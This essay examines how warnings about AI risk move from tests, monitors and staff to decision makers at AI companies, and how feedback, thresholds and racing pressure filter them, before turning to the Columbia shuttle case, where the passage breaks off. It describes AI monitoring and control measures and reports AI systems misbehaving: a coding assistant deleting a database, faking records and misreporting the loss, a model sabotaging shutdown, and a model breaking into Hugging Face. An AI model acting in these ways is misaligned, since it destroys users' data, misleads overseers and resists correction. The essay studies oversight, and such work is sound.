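# How feedback from decision makers can filter out warnings about AI risk

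## How warnings about AI systems reach the people who decide

Companies that build advanced AI systems try to find out whether a system is dangerous before it does serious harm. They test new models for hazardous abilities, run software that monitors how the models behave in use, investigate incidents and take reports from staff. An early-warning pipeline is the chain of tests, monitors, reviewers and managers that carries a sign of danger to a decision maker, a person with authority to stop, delay or change a launch, a test or a response. Many of the larger developers set out parts of this pipeline in a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing their most capable models and responding to dangerous results.

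In early August 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra. Over a few days, the results showed a large advance in programming and hacking ability. On the night of August 6, after experts had also given their assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its scale. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models one level lower, at "High".

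OpenAI's rules name the roles involved, though the announcement names nobody. Testers compile their results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group judges how capable the model is and what risk remains after safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a further rule that allows leadership to decide without the advisory group's participation.

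OpenAI acted on the warning before it was sure that Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused internal Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 18 the company had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. After further tests, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (InfoQ, 2026) reported that in expert-led testing Astra had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.

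### Where warnings come from

Astra's warning came from a capability test. Before running such a test, a developer sets a level of ability that should trigger a response. A few of these thresholds are measurable. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Most are much vaguer and use phrases like "meaningful uplift", so the tester has to decide what counts as meaningful. Even a careful test may not establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

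Automated monitors watch models at work. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for an inexpensive model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer analysis, with human reviewers for cases that need judgment. Constantin reported that OpenAI's newer monitoring samples every token (roughly, every word fragment) that a model produces, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% extra computing. Other OpenAI monitors read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. This may be getting harder. InfoQ noted that the system card for Astra, the document OpenAI published about the model's tests, records a substantial decline in how well monitors can use this reasoning.

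OpenAI no longer waits for a person to act on some alerts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. Training runs in an environment without internet access, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. When a person orders a stop, research systems must halt the model's output within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

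Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade any changes, replaced the data with more than 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly reported that the original data was unrecoverable. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites the case as evidence of a wider danger.

Staff are the remaining source of warnings. An engineer may know something no monitor would pick up, such as that a colleague rushed a test or skipped a rule. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lets employees report possible breaches anonymously.

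### Weak signals, thresholds and errors

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of danger that proves nothing by itself. For example, the research group Palisade tested whether models would let a computer shut down in the middle of a task. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told more clearly that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged it less often but did not stop entirely. This behavior may reflect resistance to human control or, at least partly, confusion about conflicting instructions.

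The threshold is the strength of evidence at which people pass a warning on or act on it. OpenAI set a low threshold for Astra, acting when it could not rule out that the model was Critical. If the company had waited until it believed the model was Critical, its restrictions might have started more than three weeks later. Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more authority, as when the Safety Advisory Group takes a test result to OpenAI's leadership.

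A warning system can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning about something harmless, such as when a monitor flags an attack but an engineer is only testing the company's own defenses. A miss is a real danger that produced no warning. One miss, at least for OpenAI's monitoring system, happened when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not running this kind of monitoring on the model because, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told the press, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

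How many alerts turn out to be false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all observed events that are real dangers. Take a monitor that scans a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, so that the base rate is 1 in 10,000. (The numbers are invented.) The monitor flags 95 of the 100, and by mistake 1% of the harmless ones:

- real alerts: 95
- false alarms: 1% of 999,900, or about 10,000
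- share of alerts that are real: 95 out of roughly 10,100, or 0.9%

The reviewers will see more than a hundred false alarms for every real danger, although the monitor is quite accurate. Suppose the company then raises the threshold, so that the monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations but catches 70 of the dangerous ones. The number of alerts falls to about 1,070, and the share that are real rises to 6.5%. This makes the reviewers' work easier and more rewarding, but the monitor now misses 30 dangerous conversations instead of 5, so the company learns about fewer of them than before.

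### Who decides

OpenAI's decision rules come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, which is why the Astra warning could interrupt training. According to the news site The Decoder's summary of the rules, the advisory group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision.

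Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, receive the report and the internal criticism after that decision. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can use the reports to say that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, and still proceed.

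Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the company replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider reading it cannot tell who would receive a warning like Astra's or who could overrule whom.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 the research organization SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. It scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on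 every criterion would have scored 54%.

Three of the criteria directly concern whether an unwelcome warning reaches decision makers: a senior officer dedicated to risk, people whose job includes challenging management, and a culture of speaking up.

| Company | Overall | Risk officer | Challenge to management | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
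| G42 | 24% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
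| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less |

(On speaking up, Stelling and colleagues count eight companies at 10% or less. Their individual scores leave room for only seven, the ones in the table.)

No company scored above 50% on challenge. OpenAI scored 50% because its leadership can bypass its advisory committee, though it scored 90% on a separate criterion for having one. Anthropic had a risk officer but no standing body to push back, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was there to make decisions or to check them. NVIDIA's 50% is based on interviews with its engineers, which seems closer to listening than to challenge. Anthropic promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, and Microsoft made the same promises more briefly. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework but did not promise not to retaliate. G42's high marks should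 be treated with some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

The scores measure published promises, so a company with good habits and a thin document will look worse than it is. A company can also look better than it is if it doesn't follow its own document. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had promised.

Some of the documents have changed since. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy, dropped its commitment to pause on its own if safety measures fell short, and published a long explanation. Staff can now make reports to at least one executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. In April, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review. I expect these changes to raise Anthropic's marks for governance and lower them for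 its readiness to stop.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, but on September 1 it still classified Astra under the existing version. Accounts differ on who does these assessments at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

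### A planned set of indicators

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. Most pipelines are designed to find risks their designers already had in mind, so the choice of which risks to list matters a lot.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, drew up such a list in February 2026 for loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer restrain or correct an AI system. They borrowed the method from Cold War intelligence analysts, who decided in advance which troop movements or missile preparations would point to an attack. An indicator, in this method, is a behavior to watch for. An indication is evidence that the behavior has occurred. The think tank proposes seven indicators:

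- scheming: covert pursuit of goals that differ from the intended ones
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorization
- goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit of a wrong goal that happened to look right in training
- drift: gradual loss of safe behavior after release

Several risky AI behaviors leave traces that a monitor could find. For instance, unexpected network connections or unusual permission requests may be signs that a system is acquiring resources.

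The indicators determine a level on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has failed and corrective measures no longer work.

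Applying the scale to the deleted database still takes a lot of judgment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated, which suggests level 2. But they also see deception, self-preservation, scheming, concealment and real damage in it, so it meets three of the four conditions for level 4. A skeptic could object that they infer motives from what may have been a badly built tool producing plausible nonsense. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world has reached.

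Somebody inside a company has to make that kind of decision, usually when a launch date is approaching and they remember how managers received the last warning. What happens to an early-warning pipeline when the people who read its warnings reward some and ignore others?

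## How decision makers' reactions change what is reported

A decision maker who gets a warning may stop a launch, order more tests, complain about the evidence or do nothing. The people who sent the warning learn from that reaction, and this changes which warnings decision makers get later. This feedback loop can work in four ways, none of which requires anyone to lie or order a cover-up.

Staff look for what interests their leaders. If the executives of an AI company ask about hacking at every meeting but never about whether the model manipulates its users, the test team will build more hacking tests and hire people who know about hacking. A year later, the company will have little evidence of manipulation, mostly because hardly anyone has looked for it, and the executives may take this as a reason to continue not to ask. Organizations can also have a motive for not looking. Stockfisch (1976),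 in *Analysis of Bureaucratic Behavior*, argued that outsiders can use knowledge of how a government office works to cut its budget, so the office puts some of its effort into not finding things out. An AI company has a similar motive if finding a danger would oblige it to delay a launch.

Complaints about false alarms raise the threshold for reporting a warning. An executive who has twice interrupted other work for a false alarm will ask for stronger evidence next time. Engineers then raise the monitor's cutoff, and reviewers hold back cases they would have reported a few months earlier. The threshold can also rise without complaints. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that early signs of dangerous behavior came from weak AI systems that seemed harmless, and that researchers are now "inoculated against concern".

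Analysts usually get one-sided feedback, because they find out whether they were right only about the warnings that someone followed up. An analyst who reports a harmless event hears about it, but one who drops a real danger hears nothing, at least until the harm occurs, and may count the case as a good decision. If engineers train a classifier (a program that sorts events into dangerous and harmless) on old case files that list every dropped event as harmless, it will give low danger scores to the kinds of danger the company has been missing.

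Finally, staff stay silent because they expect their warnings to be rejected. An engineer who has seen a colleague's warning ignored, or the colleague's career suffer, may not write the next one. Leaders who receive no warnings can't easily tell whether staff have found no problems or have stopped reporting them.

### Ansoff's filters

The management scholar Igor Ansoff described parts of this process decades ago. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) explains his view that a weak signal has to pass three filters before an organization acts on it. The surveillance filter is the set of methods people use to gather information, so leaders' interests have their effect mainly here. The mentality filter is the set of beliefs people use to judge whether a signal makes sense. One-sided feedback strengthens those beliefs because it seldom contradicts them, and a raised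 threshold means that anyone who doubts them needs more evidence. The power filter operates when managers who would lose importance if a signal were true ignore or delay it, and staff who expect this may delay the signal themselves.

Ansoff describes a signal going through the filters once. With feedback, the way decision makers respond to one signal can also make the filters stricter for the next.

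Ilmola and Kuusi tested how the wording of a question affects what people report. In April and May 2004 they worked with a global energy company that was looking for new ways to grow, and randomly assigned 170 managers and senior experts to four groups. Two groups answered an open question about anything in the business environment that might challenge the company's strategy, and the other two answered a narrower question about new opportunities. In total, 130 people submitted 342 observations. The narrower question produced 26.6% fewer observations than the open one, but they were almost as varied. The three most common categories made up 53% of the answers to the open question and about 56.5% of the answers to the narrower one.

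Discussion made more of a difference. One group wrote scenarios individually with a web tool, starting each one from three observations that most colleagues had rated irrelevant. These scenarios covered 8.7 issues on average, and about 40% of the ideas were radical. Another group did a similar task in two successive workshops. The participants deleted the parts that did not fit, then kept the four most predictable descriptions. Those descriptions covered four issues on average, with longer chains of argument.

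This evidence is thin and comes from one company. The researchers had to leave out one group's second-stage results because its task changed partway through, and the two opening questions differed in subject as well as breadth (one was about challenges, the other about opportunities). Nobody checked later whether the deleted ideas had been worth keeping. Still, the workshops show how a group can lose unusual observations while its reasoning improves. *Compensating for perceptual filters in weak signal assessments* also reports such filters, based on interviews with 13 top managers.

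### When a warning is worth sending

A threshold can be too low as well as too high. The right level depends on the base rate, p, and on the costs of the two kinds of error. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the danger were real than if the event were harmless. The rule is to warn when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

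The rule follows from comparing the expected losses of the two choices. The expected loss from staying silent is the probability that the danger is real times the loss from a miss. The expected loss from warning is the probability that the event is harmless times the loss from a false alarm. Warning therefore has the lower expected loss when the odds that the danger is real are greater than the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p), and rearranging the inequality gives the rule.

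If one event in a thousand is a real danger and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the evidence must be 999 times as probable when the event is dangerous as when it is harmless to justify a warning. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, evidence that is even slightly more probable when the event is dangerous is enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's monitor scores 10,000 events a month, of which 10 are real dangers. The harmless events' scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The real dangers' scores have the same spread but a mean of 2. The monitor is useful, but some harmless events score high and some real dangers score low. After complaints about false alarms, the company raises the score that triggers an alarm from 2 to 3.

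| Per month | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 227 | 13 |
| Real dangers reported | 5 | 1.6 |
| Misses | 5 | 8.4 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 2% | 11% |

The executives now get about 15 warnings a month instead of 232, and each warning is five times as likely to be real. To the executives, the monitor seems much better. They can't see that missed dangers have risen from 5 to 8.4, because no report lists the dangers that nobody noticed.

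Whether the change was a mistake depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. The change avoids 214 false alarms but adds 3.4 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 63 false alarms. If a false alarm takes an hour of a reviewer's time, a miss would have to do less harm than 63 hours of wasted work, and few dangers worth monitoring are that mild. But if every warning stopped a training run for two weeks, as happened with Astra, false alarms would do much more harm, and even a threshold of 3 might be too low. A low threshold makes sense for a quick look, and a much higher one for stopping work. The problem arises when executives annoyed by unnecessary stops get the engineers to raise the threshold for the quick look.

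*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched online posts for cases of AI systems scheming, scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. Under the scoring instructions, a post that claimed scheming but included no transcript, screenshot or link got a 2, and the top score was meant to be "extremely rare". The instructions also described which behaviors the search was and was not looking for. These instructions are sensible, but they build someone's expectations into the scores before any evidence is assessed.

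### How the threshold can drift

One-sided feedback can push a threshold up even if nobody complains. Suppose the company in the earlier example starts with a threshold of 2, and that this is the right level given how bad each kind of error would be. Each month it confirms five real dangers. If it treats every event below the threshold as harmless, it will conclude that the base rate is 5 in 10,000, which is half the true figure. Under the decision rule, rarer dangers require stronger evidence, so the company raises its threshold to 2.35. It then confirms only 3.6 dangers a month and concludes that they are rarer still. After six monthly rounds the threshold is about 2.7, close to where it settles, and the company misses 7.6 of the 10 dangers each month, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad a miss would be.

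A good statistician would avoid this mistake by treating unchecked events as unknown. But the mistake is easy to make when the case files have a box for "no action" and no way to record that nobody checked.

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, even when they are trying hard. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

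Haste may explain some of this. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back an answer, as if they had been pressing "no" out of habit. Wolfe's group later found that a chance to correct answers helped much less in searches more like baggage screening. The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test cases to the normal work of breast-screening radiologists, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

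These experiments involve looking at pictures, which is rather different from reading an AI system's logs. But people who review logs also see long runs of harmless cases, so the problem probably carries over at least in part.

### Checking below the threshold

The obvious remedy is to check some of the events that fell below the threshold, but it matters a lot which ones reviewers choose. With the threshold at 3, about 9,985 events a month fall below it, and 8.4 of them are real dangers. If reviewers check 100 of these events at random each month, they will find about one real danger a year.

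The reviewers can find many more real dangers by checking events just below the threshold. About 217 events a month score between 2 and 3, and 3.4 of them are real dangers. Checking half of these events, about 109, finds 1.7 real dangers a month. That is about 20 times as many as the random checks find, for nearly the same work. It also corrects much of the one-sided feedback. Because the reviewers checked half of the events in this range, they can double what they found to estimate that the company misses 3.4 dangers a month because of the higher threshold.

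Random checks are still useful because five of the 10 real dangers score below 2, a range the targeted checks never cover. These may include dangers of a kind that the monitor was not built to recognize. But such a small sample is weak evidence. When the average is one find a year, reviewers will find nothing in more than a third of years, and an executive could easily take an empty year as proof that the filter works. To estimate reliably what it is missing across the whole range of scores, a company would need to run many more checks or plant test cases with known answers.

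### Silence and agreement

Sampling scores will not recover a warning that an employee kept to themselves. In a classic experiment reported in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Rosen and Tesser (1970) arranged for volunteers to learn of a telephone message asking another participant to call home at once. The message was about good news in some sessions and bad news in others. The volunteers were more likely to tell the participant what kind of news it was when it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

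A later experiment suggests that embarrassment is a large part of the reluctance to give bad news. Bond and Anderson (1987) had students tell a test taker how well he or she had done. When the test taker could see them, the students took about twice as long to report a failure as a success. When they were out of sight, failures took no more time to report than successes. This is encouraging for anonymous reporting. But in both experiments, the news was bad for the listener, and the person giving it was a stranger with nothing at stake. An employee who warns a manager also has to think about pay and promotion.

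Pay can lead workers to agree with their managers even when the managers want the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modeled a firm that judges its workers subjectively because it has no objective measure of their work. The economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A manager wants to know some number, such as the probability that a model is dangerous, and has a rough estimate of it. A worker can get a better estimate by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the manager can only reward the worker for coming close to the manager's own estimate. This encourages work, because careful estimates and the manager's estimate both tend to be near the truth, but it also rewards the worker for finding out what the manager thinks. If tests point to a 30% chance of danger and the worker has heard the manager say 5%, an honest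 report will look like poor work.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Keeping them honest seems especially hard with early warnings, because if the company acts on a warning and nothing bad happens, nobody may ever know whether the precautions prevented the harm or the danger was never there.

Hanson doubts that the model captures real yes men. In the model, managers should hide their opinions until they receive the report, but managers surrounded by yes men usually make their opinions known. One of Hanson's explanations is that these managers' own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. In that case, telling managers to welcome dissent would not help much unless their bosses also rewarded them for it.

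Advisers may shade their advice even when they want almost the same thing as the decision maker. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the decision maker about several projects. The two share the same preferences among the projects, but the adviser gives no weight to what the decision maker would gain by choosing none of them. Under some conditions, the adviser recommends a project that looks better, although both would be better off with another. Similarly, a safety team that expected executives to reject an expensive precaution and do nothing might recommend a cheaper one that is easier to defend. The executives would then never hear that their own experts preferred the expensive one.

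### What layers of management remove

Once someone sends a warning, it may have to pass through several managers. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) argued that officials inevitably distort what they tell their superiors, and that these distortions often add up over many levels instead of canceling out. The picture that reaches the top can be too optimistic and too close to what the people there already believed and wanted. Downs described some officials as climbers, who mainly want promotion, and others as conservers, who want to keep what they have and fear change. Both have reason to soften an unwelcome warning.

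Downs was writing about organizations whose output has no market price, such as government departments, but he included units inside ordinary firms if nobody could price their work. A company's safety team seems to qualify, since its work is to prevent accidents.

Gordon Tullock, another economist, had worked for nine years in the US foreign service. He compared passing messages through a hierarchy to the children's game of whispering down a line. According to Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson, writing for Econlib, he expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. Ordinary summarizing is enough to cause these errors, though bad motives make them worse.

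Losses can grow quickly as information moves up a hierarchy. If each of six levels passes on half of the information it receives, only 1.6% gets through. If each passes on 90%, 53% reaches the top. Some real hierarchies are taller. In 2002, nurses at US veterans' hospitals reported up through nine formal layers and air traffic controllers through twelve (Light 2017, *People on People on People*). If each layer passed on 90%, 39% of the nurses' information and 28% of the controllers' would reach the top. OpenAI's formal route is shorter, with three handovers from the testers to the board's committee, although there may be team leaders in between.

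This arithmetic counts every piece of information as equally valuable, so it overstates how much a good summary loses. A manager can cut a fifty-page test report to one page and keep the conclusion, but the summary often omits qualifications, such as that the testers had only two days or that one result made no sense. According to a later Econlib article, replacing jargon with everyday words similarly makes a report easier to follow but less precise. These losses may not matter much when a warning is strong, but the odd result may be the only evidence when the signal is weak.

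Downs proposed duplicate channels, including some that bypass the middle levels. He admitted that they look wasteful, but thought leaders need them to find out how much the official channels distort information. Tullock suggested that superiors review their subordinates' work at random and without notice. In Haeffele and Hobson's reading, this would also make office politics less rewarding.

### Opposed roles

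Another approach is to assign two people to argue opposite sides. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why this can produce more information than using one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate and extend the argument.

Suppose a company plans to release a model with its usual safeguards. Evidence of danger would lead it to delay the release, and evidence of safety would lead it to relax the safeguards. If it finds both or neither, it keeps to the plan. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the company can't base pay on the evidence itself, because no outsider could verify it, so pay has to depend on the decision. A single investigator who earns a reward if the plan changes then has an incentive to stop looking after finding evidence of danger, because finding evidence of safety as well would leave the plan unchanged and forfeit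 the reward.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each search takes one unit of effort and has a 40% chance of finding evidence, and that the investigator must choose in advance whether to do one search or both. One search gives a 40% chance of the reward. Two searches give a 48% chance, the chance that exactly one succeeds. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the reward has to be at least 12.5 units to make it worthwhile. At that minimum, the company pays six units on average.

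If the company hires two advocates instead, each earns a reward only when the decision goes their way, which has a 24% chance if both search. A reward of about 4.2 units is then enough to get each of them to search. The company pays two units in total on average, which is exactly the cost of the effort, and gets the same two searches for a third of the price.

This arrangement also has drawbacks. Beniers and colleagues show that when the two advocates search over the same period, an early find by one discourages the other. To keep both working, the company also has to reward them when the plan stays the same, so it sometimes pays an advocate who found nothing. Having them search one after the other avoids this, but it either leaves each side of the question less thoroughly searched or takes more time, which companies usually lack before a launch.

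A bigger problem for early warning is that the advocates in this model can't hide or forge evidence, and whatever they find is conclusive. Weak signals are ambiguous, and an advocate for launching could explain most of them away. Still, later theory gives some support to using advisers with known biases. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, found that partisan investigators cost less to hire than impartial ones. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, studied a leader choosing between an adviser with similar views, whose information is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own, and a more biased adviser with independent or better information. They found a trade-off between the two, so the like-minded adviser is not always the better choice.

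### The case for filtering

Every company needs filters. In the example above, a company with no threshold would have to investigate 10,000 events a month to find 10 real dangers. Leaders have even less time than reviewers. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) records Downs's observation that the longer the messages are, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. An executive who read every test log would hear from hardly anyone. The political scientist Richard Betts went further and argued that some intelligence failures are unavoidable.

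Choosing the size of an expert team involves a similar compromise. The later Econlib article argues that large teams gather more information than small ones but pass it on less reliably, so the best size is somewhere in between. Ilmola and Kuusi wanted companies to open their filters, but accepted that this lets in noise. They recommended narrow, well-argued analysis where resources are scarce and the environment is fairly predictable. Frontier AI meets only the first of these conditions, since reviewers' time is scarce but the field is not very predictable.

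False alarms can also be dangerous. During the Cold War, American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks several times, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how close these reports brought the world to nuclear war. Lowering the threshold for launching missiles in return would have been very dangerous. By contrast, an AI company that pauses training by mistake loses time and money but can usually start again.

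Decision makers may also doubt the motives of the people who warn them. Downs described zealots, officials who are loyal to one narrow policy and seek power partly to advance it. A safety team may get more staff and influence when executives are worried, so an executive has some reason to discount what it reports. Employees who expect this discount may exaggerate to make up for it, which then justifies a larger discount. Executives are then most likely to dismiss an honest employee who reports a weak signal in measured words.

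These are good arguments for having a threshold and for being skeptical, but they don't justify ignoring events below the threshold. In the worked example, checking half of the events just under it takes 109 reviews a month, about half the number of false alarms the company avoided by raising the threshold.

### Warnings between rival companies

Distrust is even greater when the warning comes from a competitor. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about catastrophic risks from AI. A rival who already suspects a sales pitch, or an attempt to slow competitors down, will find the essay easy to dismiss, even though the timing does not show that it was insincere.

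*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) treats this suspicion as a separate cause of delay. In the model, two competing labs each have a private early-warning system. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap, where hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. Both labs fear losing their position in the race, so they set their thresholds for acting so high that even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together.

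The decision rule above helps to explain why. A racing lab that pauses for a false alarm gives up some of its lead, but it would suffer only part of the harm from a miss, because a catastrophe would also hurt everyone else. If the lab in the worked example counted only a third of the total harm from a miss, its best threshold would rise from 2 to about 2.55, even if it knew the base rate exactly.

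Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the part of the danger that a lab imposes on others the hazard externality. In Gan's illustrative model, three racing labs get through rapid AI takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they devote to research would extend this to 69 months. One lab's restraint does not slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but limited disaster, would change little unless it changed what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them liable for damage.

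The numbers from these models depend on their assumptions, but decision makers do face the pressure the models describe. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in September 2026, arguing that China would not pause. Two months earlier, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, which makes a mistaken pause look very expensive.

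A second result of the racing-labs model is that a lab can undermine trust in all the evidence labs share if it shares only its most alarming evidence to make a warning seem more severe. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival lab is close to being able to verify it itself.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending an alert when the same kind of jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) works on systems at two or more labs, or when several labs cross a dangerous-capability threshold in the same period. Nobody would have to rely on one company's word. But a new danger will often appear first at the most advanced lab, and no alert would go out until a competitor had caught up.

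## The Columbia shuttle in 2003 and the images managers did not request

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, and its contractors asked three times for military pictures of the wing in orbit but never got them. On February 1, the shuttle broke apart during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The case is useful for studying the feedback loop because investigators recovered emails, logs and meeting tapes that show what people believed before they knew how the flight would end. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) is the main source for the events below.

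### How foam became a maintenance matter

NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding foam that could endanger the shuttle. Parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail pressed lightly into them left a mark. Foam came off anyway. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles because of debris. In 1983 a large piece broke away from the bipod ramp, a block of foam near the point where the tank attaches to the shuttle. NASA logged this as an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that someone had to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Workers repaired the tiles, and managers closed the anomaly without correcting the cause of the foam loss.

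Each safe landing made the next strike easier to accept. By 1990 NASA was calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair job between flights, and by 1993 it was classifying foam strikes as "in-family", or within past experience. There had been at least one close call, in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The shuttle may have survived only because there was a thick aluminum plate under the tile. The day after launch, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm.

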